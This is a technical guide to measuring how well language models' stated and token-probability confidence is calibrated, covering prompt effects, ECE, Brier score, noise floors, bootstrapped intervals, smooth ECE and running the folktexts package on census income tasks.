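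Answer style probably explains part of the effect. After a bare question, a chat model is likely to begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even if the model would give the same answer in a full sentence. When the models chose a lettered option, the effect was much smaller for four of the five models (at most 0.057) but remained large for Qwen3.5-9B. Multiple-choice scores on the census tasks may therefore be less fragile than the headline figures suggest, though Kim and Kang tested only questions with an answer key.

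Stated confidence appears more stable across wordings, at least in larger models. *Look It Up* (2025) asks for confidence in two different wordings on 100 questions and finds that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average of 0.91 across several wordings, but less stable results for models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, especially with verbal categories.

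A high correlation between two wordings' scores suggests similar ranking but not similar calibration. If a new wording raised every score by 0.10, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but a calibrated model would become ten points overconfident. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar shift in average stated confidence, which rose when short approving, critical or even irrelevant remarks were added before the question. Telling the models to match their confidence to their token probabilities made no significant difference.

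The scale on which a model states its confidence also affects the score. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a scale of 0 to 100 with verbal labels and concludes that stated confidence is not a stable property of a model. Dai and Wang varied the end points of numerical scales and converted each rating c on a scale from l to u into a score of (c − l) / (u − l). A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 100 but 0.875 on a scale of 60 to 100, so a model that kept writing numbers near 95 would appear less confident only because the scale had changed. In all seven models that Dai and Wang compared, ratings from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than ratings from 0 to 100, but that is an advantage in ranking, not necessarily in calibration.

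### Chat templates and who gave the answer

Software for a chat model wraps each message in a chat template, which consists of fixed text and markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on MMLU with and without their templates. Using the templates raised the calibration error by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

A template can also add instructions that the analyst never wrote. Qwen2.5's template, for example, inserts a sentence telling the model its name and developer. Two teams using the same question can therefore send the model different text.

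The template also determines whether an answer appears to come from the model or the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers in both ways and asked for the model's confidence. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with verbal categories. For GPT-5.2 the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

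They attribute this to overconfidence in a model's own answers. However, the prompts also differed slightly in wording (one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer"), so the position of the answer may not explain the whole difference.

In the same experiment, only one of the four options could be correct, so a model's confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. When each option appeared as the model's own answer, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

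### Temperature and reasoning

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A temperature of T raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answer letters have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.90 and 0.10, and a temperature of 2 to about 0.63 and 0.37. For multiple-choice scoring, the analyst should therefore read the probabilities at a temperature of 1, which leaves them unchanged.

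At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely token. This makes a stated number easier to reproduce, but it makes the sampling method useless, because every sample is the same and the confidence is always 1. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* notes that default temperatures differ between providers, so relying on the default is risky.

If a model reasons before it answers, a letter probability read at the end mostly shows which conclusion the reasoning reached. Suppose the reasoning about one person ends in "above $50,000" in 60% of runs and in the opposite answer in the rest, and the model always gives the letter matching its conclusion a probability of 0.99. A single run then gives "above $50,000" a score of 0.99 or 0.01. Averaging over many runs gives about 0.60 but takes many times the compute.

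Such an average may not be calibrated either. Nakkiran and colleagues used the sampling method to compare one-word replies, full sentences and step-by-step reasoning. Only base models that replied in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. They explain that a model can be calibrated in this sense only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is hard when the answer depends on a calculation it hasn't done yet.

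### Refusals and unreadable replies

A chat model may decline to guess a stranger's income, or reply without giving a number. Multiple-choice scoring hides these refusals, because the model always assigns some probability to the two answer letters. With written replies, the analyst must decide whether to drop the case, ask again or fill in a value.

Dropping the cases a model refuses to score changes the population being evaluated. Suppose a model refuses to score 100 of 1,000 people and is perfectly calibrated on the other 900. If the event happened to 20% of the 100, scoring them all 0.50 would create a 30-point error for a tenth of the population. Leaving them out would give an error of zero, but only for the 900 people the model scored.

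Unreadable replies differ systematically from readable ones. Kim and Kang limited replies to 32 tokens and dropped those without a readable answer and probability. Ministral-3-8B had the lowest share of usable replies, 89.8% on a dataset of common misconceptions, because its long answers often reached the limit before the probability. When the expected label was missing, their software took the first number between 0 and 1. This rule supplied 331 of 19,604 scores, and leaving those out barely changed the results.

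Evaluators also need a rule for ratings outside the requested scale. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence between 3 and 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside that range. Counting a rating of 90 as 38, the top of the scale, would record a failure to follow the instructions as complete certainty.

### What to report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask for every evaluation to state whether it tests token probabilities, stated confidence or behaviour such as hedging. Kim and Kang go further, with a checklist for comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence. For another team to reproduce a score, a report needs at least:

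- the exact model version and, for a commercial service, the dates of the requests
- the full prompt for one real case, including the chat template and any text it adds
- for answer confidence, the prompt that produced the answer, and whether the answer later appeared as the model's or the user's
- the tokens that supplied the score, with or without a leading space, and how the analyst combined them
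- the option orders and the average total probability of the letters
- the scale or verbal labels, and the rule for turning a reply into a number
- the temperature, the number of samples, the length limit and whether the model reasoned first
- the number of refusals and unreadable replies, and what the analyst did with them

Even this may not reproduce every digit. Kim and Kang found that the scores of Qwen3.5-9B changed with padding, the filler tokens that make prompts the same length so that a computer can process them together. They ran that model on one prompt at a time and published their code and the models' outputs. Another team can use those outputs to try a different reading rule without running the model again, even if the provider has since withdrawn that version of the model.

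## Calculating calibration error and its uncertainty

Once every case has a score and an outcome, measuring calibration is arithmetic. Suppose a model scores 1,000 people, 460 of whom have the event:

| Score | People | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 |

The model is overconfident, because its low scores are too low and its high scores are too high. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes 82 major measures of calibration and estimates that researchers have recently proposed about ten new ones a year. Most tests of language models use only a few of these measures.

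### Expected calibration error

To calculate the ECE, the analyst sorts the cases into bins by score, finds the gap between the mean score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − y_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, s_b is the bin's mean score and y_b is its observed frequency. In the example, each score can have its own bin:

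0.4 × |0.1 − 0.2| + 0.2 × |0.5 − 0.5| + 0.4 × |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.12

The average person's score is therefore 12 percentage points away from the frequency for people with that score.

Real scores usually take many values, so each bin must cover a range. Equal-width bins divide the scale evenly, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Equal-count bins each contain the same number of cases, so they are narrow where scores are common and wide where they are rare. The formula is the same for both. Cruz and colleagues use ten equal-width bins for their main results and also report a version with equal-count bins.

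A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The example's points are (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.7). The line through them is flatter than the diagonal, as is typical of an overconfident model. If a model over-predicts, its points all lie below the diagonal. Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's mean score rather than its midpoint, which can be misleading when most of the bin's scores are near one edge.

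For a question with four options, analysts usually check only the option the model chose, comparing the model's confidence with how often choices made at similar confidence are correct. This can miss errors in the other probabilities. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. Because the doctor needs the 10% to be right as well, Kumar, Liang and Ma also define an error that checks every option separately.

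### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (score − outcome)²

A person with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. In the example, the people with a score of 0.1 add 68 in total, those with 0.5 add 50 and those with 0.9 add 100. The sum is 218, so the Brier score is 0.218.

The score can be split into three parts, Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

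- reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (s_b − y_b)²
- resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (y_b − y)²
- uncertainty = y × (1 − y)

and y is the event rate in the whole population, here 0.46.

Reliability is the calibration error with squared gaps, so despite its name, lower is better. It is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.020. Resolution measures how well the scores separate people with different chances of the event. The three groups have event rates of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70, and their squared distances from 0.46 average 0.0504. Uncertainty is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.2484, and it depends only on the population. The parts add up as they should:

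0.020 − 0.0504 + 0.2484 = 0.218

This split is exact when everyone in a bin has the same score. If scores vary within bins, it leaves a remainder, which is usually small. Kumar and colleagues use only two parts, the squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term, which is 0.2484 − 0.0504 = 0.198 in this example.

Because uncertainty depends on the event rate, Brier scores from different tasks aren't comparable. If an event happens to 1% of people, scoring everyone 0.01 gives a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks far better than 0.218 but takes no skill beyond knowing the event rate. Gopalan and Hu point out that even within a single task, a high squared error may mean either that the outcomes are unpredictable or that the model has missed a pattern in them, and the score alone doesn't show which.

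### AUC, accuracy and confidence bias

To calculate the AUC, the analyst compares every person who had the event with every person who didn't, which makes 460 × 540 = 248,400 pairs here. The person with the event has the higher score in 149,600 pairs, and the scores are tied in 69,200. Counting ties as half,

AUC = (149,600 + 34,600) / 248,400 = 0.74

Calculating accuracy requires a cutoff, usually 0.5. The model correctly classifies 320 of the people it scores 0.1 and 280 of those it scores 0.9. It also correctly classifies 100 of the 200 people it scores 0.5, whichever class the analyst assigns them. The accuracy is therefore 700 / 1,000 = 0.70.

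ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Cruz and colleagues add a signed measure:

confidence bias = mean confidence − accuracy

A risk score of 0.1 counts as 0.9 confidence in "no", so mean confidence in the example is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.82. The bias is 0.82 − 0.70 = +0.12, where a positive value means overconfidence. Cruz and colleagues write the formula as a sum over bins, but the total is the same without bins because the formula takes no absolute values.

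The bias equals the ECE in this example because all the errors are in the direction of overconfidence. When a model is overconfident about some cases and underconfident about others, the signed errors offset each other and the bias is smaller than the ECE. The bias can even be zero for miscalibrated risk scores, as in the first section's example of a model whose scores were all ten points too low. For risk scores, it therefore also helps to report the mean score minus the event rate. In the current example, this is 0.50 − 0.46 = +0.04, so the model over-predicts slightly as well as being overconfident.

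### A perfect ECE from a useless model

The same 1,000 people can be scored in two other ways. The adjusted scores replace 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with the observed frequencies, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The constant score gives everyone 0.46.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Accuracy | Confidence bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.218 | 0.74 | 0.70 | +0.12 |
| Adjusted: 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0 |
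| Constant: 0.46 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0 |

The adjustment removes all of the calibration error without changing the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same. The Brier score falls by 0.020, which equals the reliability term. The constant score also has an ECE of zero, as does any constant score equal to the event rate.

The constant score has a lower ECE than the original model, but the original model is more useful for most purposes because its scores can still separate a group with a 70% chance of the event from one with a 20% chance. Reports of ECE should therefore include at least one measure that reflects how well the scores distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people, such as the Brier score or AUC.

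Something similar happens when developers train language models to state their confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for miscalibrated confidence. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones did not rise. The model had mostly changed how often it gave each of a few common confidence values, which brought its average confidence close to its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

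### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability raises the expected penalty.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose the true chance of the event is p and the forecaster states s. The penalty is (1 − s)² with probability p and s² with probability 1 − p, so on average it is

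p × (1 − s)² + (1 − p) × s² = p × (1 − p) + (s − p)²

The forecaster can't change p × (1 − p), and the other term is zero only when s = p.

The absolute difference between score and outcome is not a proper penalty, because it rewards false certainty. If the chance of an event is 0.2, a forecaster who states 0.2 has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, but stating 0 reduces this to 0.2.

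The formula also shows why a model that can tell the groups apart always gets a worse expected Brier score by stating the average, 0.46. For the group whose true rate is 0.20, stating 0.46 adds (0.46 − 0.20)² = 0.0676 to the expected penalty. These additions average 0.0504 across the three groups, which is the resolution from the earlier split and the whole difference between the constant score's 0.248 and the adjusted scores' 0.198. If a model can't tell the groups apart, the average is its best honest forecast, and the Brier score rightly doesn't penalize it for stating the average.

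ECE has no such protection because it compares scores with frequencies only within groups that the scores define. If a model gives everyone the same score, the only group is the whole population.

A proper scoring rule determines which forecast scores best on average, but training may not find that forecast. Wang and colleagues used one such rule, the Brier score, as their penalty. They explain that the model rarely wrote low confidence values, so training had few chances to reward them.

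Log loss is another strictly proper rule. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.01 has a penalty of 4.6 if the event occurs, and one that gives it 0 has an infinite penalty. A single confident mistake can therefore dominate the average, whereas the Brier penalty for one case is never more than 1.

### How the bins change the answer

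ECE can miss large errors when some scores in a bin are too high and others are too low. Suppose the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 contains 100 people scored 0.51, of whom 20 have the event, and 100 people scored 0.59, of whom 90 do. The bin's mean score is 0.55 and its observed frequency is 110 / 200 = 0.55, so it adds nothing to the ECE. But each person's score is 31 percentage points away from the observed frequency for that score. Splitting the bin at 0.55 would make the ECE include these errors.

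Kumar and colleagues prove that the calibration error measured by averaging within bins is never larger than the true error. For any choice of bins, they also construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They then measured an image classifier's error with different numbers of bins. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, and they conclude from finer bins that the true error was at least twice as large. Some of the increase with finer bins is likely to be noise, however, because each bin contains fewer cases.

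Even the rule for scores on the edge of a bin can change the ECE. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) puts a score on a boundary in the upper bin, whereas Kumar and colleagues put it in the lower one. The choice hardly affects scores with many decimals, but language models often write round numbers, which fall on the boundaries of ten equal-width bins. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 to 100 people each, and the event happens to 55, 40 and 55 of them, respectively. If 0.50 goes in the lower bin, its error cancels the one at 0.45 and the ECE is 0. If it goes in the upper bin, the ECE is 0.067.

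When a model gives only a few distinct scores, the analyst can avoid these problems by giving each score its own bin. Equal-count bins work badly here because the software must either split people with identical scores arbitrarily between bins or let the bins differ in size.

Changing the number of bins can also change which of two models looks better calibrated, as in two studies cited by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*. An ECE reported without the type and number of bins is therefore incomplete, and a comparison is more convincing if it holds for several binning choices.

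### The noise floor

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite sample. If 100 people each have a 50% chance of the event, it will usually happen to slightly more or fewer than 50 of them. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between the predicted and observed rates, so deviations in either direction raise it.

The size of this effect follows from the binomial distribution. In a bin of n cases with a true rate of p, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a bell-shaped distribution, the average absolute deviation is about 0.80 times the standard deviation. A perfectly calibrated bin therefore has an average gap of about

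0.80 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores 1,000 cases, spread evenly over ten equal-width bins. By chance, the mean score and the observed rate will differ by an average of about 0.04 in a bin around 0.45 or 0.55, and by about 0.017 in the lowest and highest bins. The average over all ten bins is about 0.03, which is the ECE the model will typically have. With 160,000 cases, the size of the census test used by Cruz and colleagues, the same even spread gives a typical ECE of about 0.0025.

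For evenly spread scores, M bins and N cases, a useful approximation is

noise floor ≈ 0.32 × √(M / N)

Halving the floor takes four times as many cases. With 1,000 cases, increasing the number of bins from 10 to 100 raises the floor from 0.03 to about 0.10. A set of 50 forecasting questions in ten bins has a floor of about 0.14, so an ECE of 0.14 on such a set is not evidence of miscalibration.

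The floor also depends on the model's accuracy. For a model that answers 95% of the questions in a bin correctly, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, compared with 0.24 for one that answers 60% correctly. The noise scales with the square root of p(1 − p), so it is more than twice as large for the less accurate model, even if both are perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports this dependence on accuracy in image classifiers and calls it especially problematic. On a small test set, part of the less accurate model's higher ECE may be noise.

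Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias directly in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating perfectly calibrated models whose scores were distributed like those of a real image classifier. In a million simulated samples of 200 cases each, the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically well above zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. This makes sense because when the true gap is large, noise is about as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width ones throughout their experiments, which used squared gaps.

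Binning therefore biases the estimate of calibration error downward, and noise biases it upward. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that minimizes the total bias increases with the sample size, so no fixed number is right for every test.

### Confidence intervals

Bootstrapping estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of cases. In the worked example, the analyst draws 1,000 people at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. Doing this many times, say 1,000, gives a range of values, and the middle 95% form a 95% interval. For the original scores, the interval for the ECE is roughly 0.10 to 0.15.

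The draws should match how the data arose. If cases belong together, such as members of a household or questions about the same election, the analyst should draw whole groups, or the interval will be too narrow. Even a correct interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling cases, and a different prompt could move the result far outside it.

Bootstrapping doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE. The adjusted scores in the example have an ECE of exactly 0, but the frequencies in nearly every resample differ a little from the scores. The resulting interval is about 0.005 to 0.04, which excludes the measured value. An interval above zero is therefore not enough to show that a model is miscalibrated.

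An analyst can test for miscalibration by comparing the measured ECE with what a perfectly calibrated model would produce. Lane describes a method for this called consistency resampling. The analyst draws scores from the data but simulates the outcomes from an assumed relationship between score and frequency. Under perfect calibration, a person with a score of 0.9 has the simulated event with probability 0.9. The p-value is the share of simulations with an ECE at least as high as the measured one. For the original scores, the simulated ECE averages about 0.015, so the measured 0.12 is far too high to be noise.

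With enough data, the test will reject the hypothesis of calibration for almost any real model. An ECE of 0.01 on 160,000 cases is four times the noise floor, so it is almost certainly not due to chance, but an error of one percentage point may not matter to anyone using the scores. Lane notes that modern practice is to use the p-value as an aid to understanding the data rather than to reject calibration outright.

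### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose one model gives the original scores and a second model gives the adjusted ones. Their Brier scores are 0.218 and 0.198, with 95% intervals of about 0.20 to 0.24 and 0.19 to 0.21. The intervals overlap, so the difference might seem uncertain.

But both models scored the same people, and much of the variation affects them equally. If a sample includes more people who were scored 0.9 but didn't have the event, both Brier scores get worse. A paired comparison removes this shared variation. In each resample, the analyst calculates both scores for the same people and records the difference. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.012 to 0.028, which is clearly above zero.

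The paired method works best with measures such as the Brier score, which are simple averages over cases. With ECE, the two models may have different noise floors, and pairing doesn't remove that difference. Lane notes that formal tests comparing two models' calibration are much less common than tests of one model, because it is hard to work out how the difference would vary by chance.

### Debiased estimates

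Some of the noise can be subtracted. Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology for the squared calibration error, which is the reliability term of the Brier score:

debiased error = Σ (n_b / N) × [(s_b − y_b)² − y_b(1 − y_b)/(n_b − 1)]

The subtracted term estimates the squared gap that chance alone would produce in the bin. In the worked example, the correction reduces the squared error only slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0194, because each group is large. The correction matters more when the real error is small. For the perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 cases in ten bins, the uncorrected squared error averages about 0.0017 (square root 0.04), and the corrected error averages about zero.

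The estimate can be negative, as it is for the adjusted scores (−0.0006), even though the true squared error can't be. A perfectly calibrated model has a true error of zero, so an estimator that is right on average must sometimes give negative values for it. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would bring back some of the bias.

In the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only with the square root of that number when the correction is applied. Using four times as many bins would therefore require about four times as many cases without the correction and about twice as many with it. Kumar and colleagues also offer a similar correction for ordinary ECE, but describe it as a heuristic without a proof.

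Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of equal-count bins from the data. Their method starts with two bins and adds more as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. In their simulations, it did better than the debiased estimate for miscalibrated models and worse for perfectly calibrated ones. The method assumes that the outcome is more frequent at higher scores. They justify this assumption for models trained on the task, but it may not hold for a language model that has never seen the task's outcomes. If such a model gives some high-risk people lower scores than low-risk people, the method will stop adding bins early and could hide the error.

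### Distance from calibration

Even without noise, ECE can jump when the scores shift slightly or the bins change. In the earlier example, a model gives 0.51 to every case with the event and 0.49 to every other case. If the two groups are equally large, its ECE is 0.49, but moving every score by 0.01, to 0.50, would make it perfectly calibrated. The choice of bins can change the ECE by the same amount. With ten equal-width bins, the two scores fall on opposite sides of a boundary and the ECE is 0.49, but with 15 they share the middle bin and the ECE is 0.

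Błasiok and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that the field needs a clear definition of what calibration measures are trying to estimate. They propose the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated:

distance = smallest average of |score − g|, over all perfectly calibrated sets of scores g

For the model above, the distance is only 0.01, even though it was the first section's example of extreme miscalibration. Treating all its scores as "about 50%" gives a forecast that is nearly calibrated but very uninformative.

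Calculating the distance exactly is difficult, so researchers look for measures that stay close to it. One is smooth calibration error, for which *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) gives the formula

smooth calibration error = largest average of w(score) × (score − outcome)

where w can be any function that changes no faster than the score does. If w could jump freely between −1 and 1, the formula would give the ordinary ECE. For the model above, ECE multiplies the errors at 0.49 by 1 and those at 0.51 by −1, so that they add up. In smooth calibration error, the two multipliers can differ by at most 0.02, and the result is about 0.005.

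These measures can only approximate the distance, because they use only scores and outcomes, while the exact distance also depends on the features of the cases. Błasiok and colleagues prove that any such measure can be off by as much as a square root, so a measured value of 0.01 could correspond to a true distance on the order of 0.1.

Analysts who want to keep using bins can shift all the boundaries together by a random amount and add the average bin width to the resulting calibration error. This gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With ten equal-width bins, however, the added width is about 0.1, so the bound is of little use for a model that is already well calibrated.

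### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, suggest that binned ECE has remained popular partly because people can see it in a reliability diagram. Their alternative replaces the bins with a moving average and also comes with a diagram. At each point t on the score scale, it averages the differences between outcome and score, giving the most weight to cases whose scores are near t. It then adds up the absolute values along the scale:

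smooth ECE = ∫ |average of K(t, score) × (outcome − score)| dt

The weight K follows a bell curve around t, adjusted at 0 and 1 to avoid distortion there. Because the curve has no edges, a small change in a score can't move a case into a different group.

The curve needs to be wide enough to smooth out noise but narrow enough not to average away real errors. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the data to set the width. Widening the curve never increases the error, so there is exactly one width that equals the error it produces, and they use that one. Models with larger errors therefore get wider curves.

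For the model with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, the smooth ECE is about 0.06, the ordinary ECE is 0.49 and the distance from calibration is 0.01. On a less extreme example dataset from Błasiok and Nakkiran, the ordinary ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the smooth ECE is 0.138, with a bootstrapped uncertainty of 0.016. The two measures will often be fairly close, but values of one shouldn't be compared with values of the other.

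Nakkiran and colleagues use smooth ECE in their tests of language models. Their diagrams show the distribution of confidence as a grey histogram and mark the mean confidence and accuracy with a cross. The histogram is useful because a curve can suggest serious miscalibration in a region with very few cases.

Smooth ECE shares a weakness with ordinary ECE, in that a constant score equal to the event rate gets a perfect result. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) compared recalibrated image classifiers and found that smooth ECE plots made it much harder to choose between two recalibration methods, because the plots didn't show sharpness. The paper instead plots calibration and sharpness together, using the Brier score.

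## Running the measurement with folktexts and other packages

Folktexts, a free Python package by Cruz and colleagues, automates the measurement, from writing the prompts to calculating the calibration error. It was released on 19 July 2024 (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *folktexts*, 2024). The June 2026 documentation describes version 0.6.0, which still uses the original paper's prompts by default.

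### The parts of the package

Folktexts divides the work among four kinds of object:

- A dataset holds the records and splits them at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.
- A task names the feature columns and the outcome column, and contains the text for each column's codes.
- A classifier connects a model to a task. Its `predict_proba` call takes table rows and returns risk scores.
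- A benchmark runs the classifier on the test records and saves the metrics and plots.

Folktexts has three classifiers, one for hosted models and two for models on the analyst's own machine. One of the local classifiers uses Transformers, the standard Hugging Face library, and the other uses vLLM. In folktexts' *Updates*, the developers report that vLLM typically processes cases 5 to 30 times as fast as Transformers. vLLM has been the command-line default since version 0.4.0.

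Analysts can also supply their own table. One folktexts example maps 11 columns of a US medical expenditure survey to text. If a mapping is missing a code, the prompt shows "N/A" by default, so searching the prompts for "N/A" before running anything helps catch missing codes.

### A first run on 1% of the data

A small run of the income task needs only a few lines:

```
pip install 'folktexts[vllm]'
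mkdir data results

run_acs_benchmark \
  --model meta-llama/Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct \
  --task ACSIncome \
  --data-dir data \
  --results-dir results \
  --subsampling 0.01
```

This downloads the census data if necessary, keeps 1% of it and tests the model on a tenth of that sample, which is 1,665 people. Without the last option, the test set has 166,450 people. Adding `--numeric-risk-prompting` prompts the model for a written probability instead of an answer letter.

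To score a hosted model, the analyst installs `folktexts[apis]`, gives a model name such as `openai/gpt-4o-mini` and adds `--use-web-api-model`. This doesn't require a graphics card. At the default limit of 5,000 requests a minute, scoring the full test set with both option orders would take at least 67 minutes.

Llama 3.2 3B Instruct is a small instruction-tuned model from 2024. The developers tested it on 1,665 people with three prompt settings in the notebook version of folktexts' *Configuring prompts*:

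| Setting | AUC | ECE | Accuracy with a fitted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, default prompt | 0.800 | 0.394 | 69.2% |
| Multiple choice, broader categories in a comma-separated list | 0.817 | 0.420 | 69.8% |
| Numeric prompting | 0.663 | 0.252 | 70.2% |

Numeric prompting gave the lowest calibration error but by far the worst ranking, so an analyst who looked only at the ECE would choose the setting that is worst at separating high earners from low earners. The accuracies are too close to rank the settings. Each has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points from the test sample alone, and the developers chose the cutoffs using only 100 training records. The second setting also changes both the width of the categories and the layout, so we can't tell from the table which mattered.

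### Raw scores before the summary

The benchmark saves each person's score in a CSV file and records the file's location under `predictions_path`. An analyst can also get the scores directly in Python:

```
from folktexts import TransformersLLMClassifier
from folktexts.acs import ACSDataset
from folktexts.llm_utils import load_model_tokenizer

model, tokenizer = load_model_tokenizer("meta-llama/Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct")
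dataset = ACSDataset.make_from_task("ACSIncome")
dataset.subsample(0.01)

clf = TransformersLLMClassifier(
    model=model, tokenizer=tokenizer, task="ACSIncome")
X_test, y_test = dataset.get_test()
scores = clf.predict_proba(X_test)
```

The interface follows scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library whose `predict_proba` method returns one column per class, so it is worth checking the array's shape before treating it as one score per person.

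The first things to look at are the number of distinct scores, their mean and a histogram. These would have exposed a fault described in the folktexts release notes. When the developers compared vLLM with Transformers on the same multiple-choice questions in a chat format, the small model Qwen3-1.7B produced 425 distinct scores under vLLM but only three under Transformers. The developers describe the vLLM result as much better, and its AUC was 0.190 higher, but its ECE was also 0.265 higher, which is worse. The three Transformers scores were probably close enough to the event rate to give a low ECE, as a constant score near that rate would. The developers traced the fault to the Transformers side and didn't find it in three larger Qwen3 models.

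The summary can also contain a clue about the direction of the error. Folktexts saves two versions of the ECE, `ece` with equal-width bins and `ece_quantile` with equal-count bins. In a 1% run of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the income task, shown in folktexts' *Example*, both are 0.2476 and agree to 15 decimal places. This happens when the scores err in the same direction in every bin, because then

ECE = |mean score − event rate|

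whatever the bins are. About 37% of people in this task have the event, so the model's mean score must have been near 0.62 or near 0.12. The raw scores would show at once which it was. By contrast, a conventional gradient-boosted model in folktexts' *Render paper plots and tables* has values of 0.0077 and 0.0071, so its small errors probably go in both directions.

The benchmark also saves the Brier score, log loss, AUC, accuracy and comparisons between groups, such as racial groups. The plots include histograms of the scores, overall and by outcome, and a reliability diagram for each group.

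Group comparisons need care in a small run. In the folktexts documentation, a 1% run of Mistral 7B Instruct has an accuracy difference of 1 between groups, so every prediction was wrong in one group and right in another. These groups almost certainly contained very few people. The current default leaves out groups with less than 4% of the sample, but a 1% run can still include a group as small as 67 people. With ten bins, the noise floor for a group of that size is about 0.12.

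### Options that change the result

These are the main settings and their defaults in the current folktexts reference:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `correct_order_bias` | On | Averages the scores over the option orders |
| `numeric_risk_prompting` | Off | Asks for a number and reads its digits |
| `cot_prompting` | Off | Lets the model reason, then reads a written percentage |
| `use_chat_template` | Off | Wraps the prompt in a local model's chat format |
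| `system_prompt` | Depends on the question type | Puts general instructions before the question in a chat |
| `few_shot_config` | None | Adds solved examples to the prompt |
| `population_filter` | None | Keeps only records with a given value in one column |
| `feature_subset` | None | Hides some of the features |
| `fit_threshold` | 0 | Keeps the yes-or-no cutoff at 0.5 |

Local and hosted models may receive different text under the default settings, which is easy to miss. A hosted model gets a system prompt, which for multiple-choice questions ends with an instruction to respond with a single answer choice. A local model gets no system prompt unless the analyst turns on the chat template.

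Version 0.6.0 also changed `system_prompt=None`, which used to select the default system prompt and now removes it. An old script with this setting can still run but produce different scores, so a report should state the versions of both folktexts and the model.

The system message may still contain text after the system prompt is removed. Llama 3.2's own template, for example, adds a knowledge cutoff and the current date. The developers' example prompt includes both a survey from 2018 and a current date of 9 June 2026. A rerun on another day would send slightly different text, and the model might adjust its income estimates to the later year.

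Few-shot prompting puts solved examples from the training data before the question. By default, folktexts draws new examples for every person, which adds some noise to the scores. Setting `reuse_examples=True` uses the same examples for everyone. The `balanced` setting draws equal numbers of examples with and without the event. In the income task, this could push scores up, because half of the examples have high incomes compared with 37% of the population.

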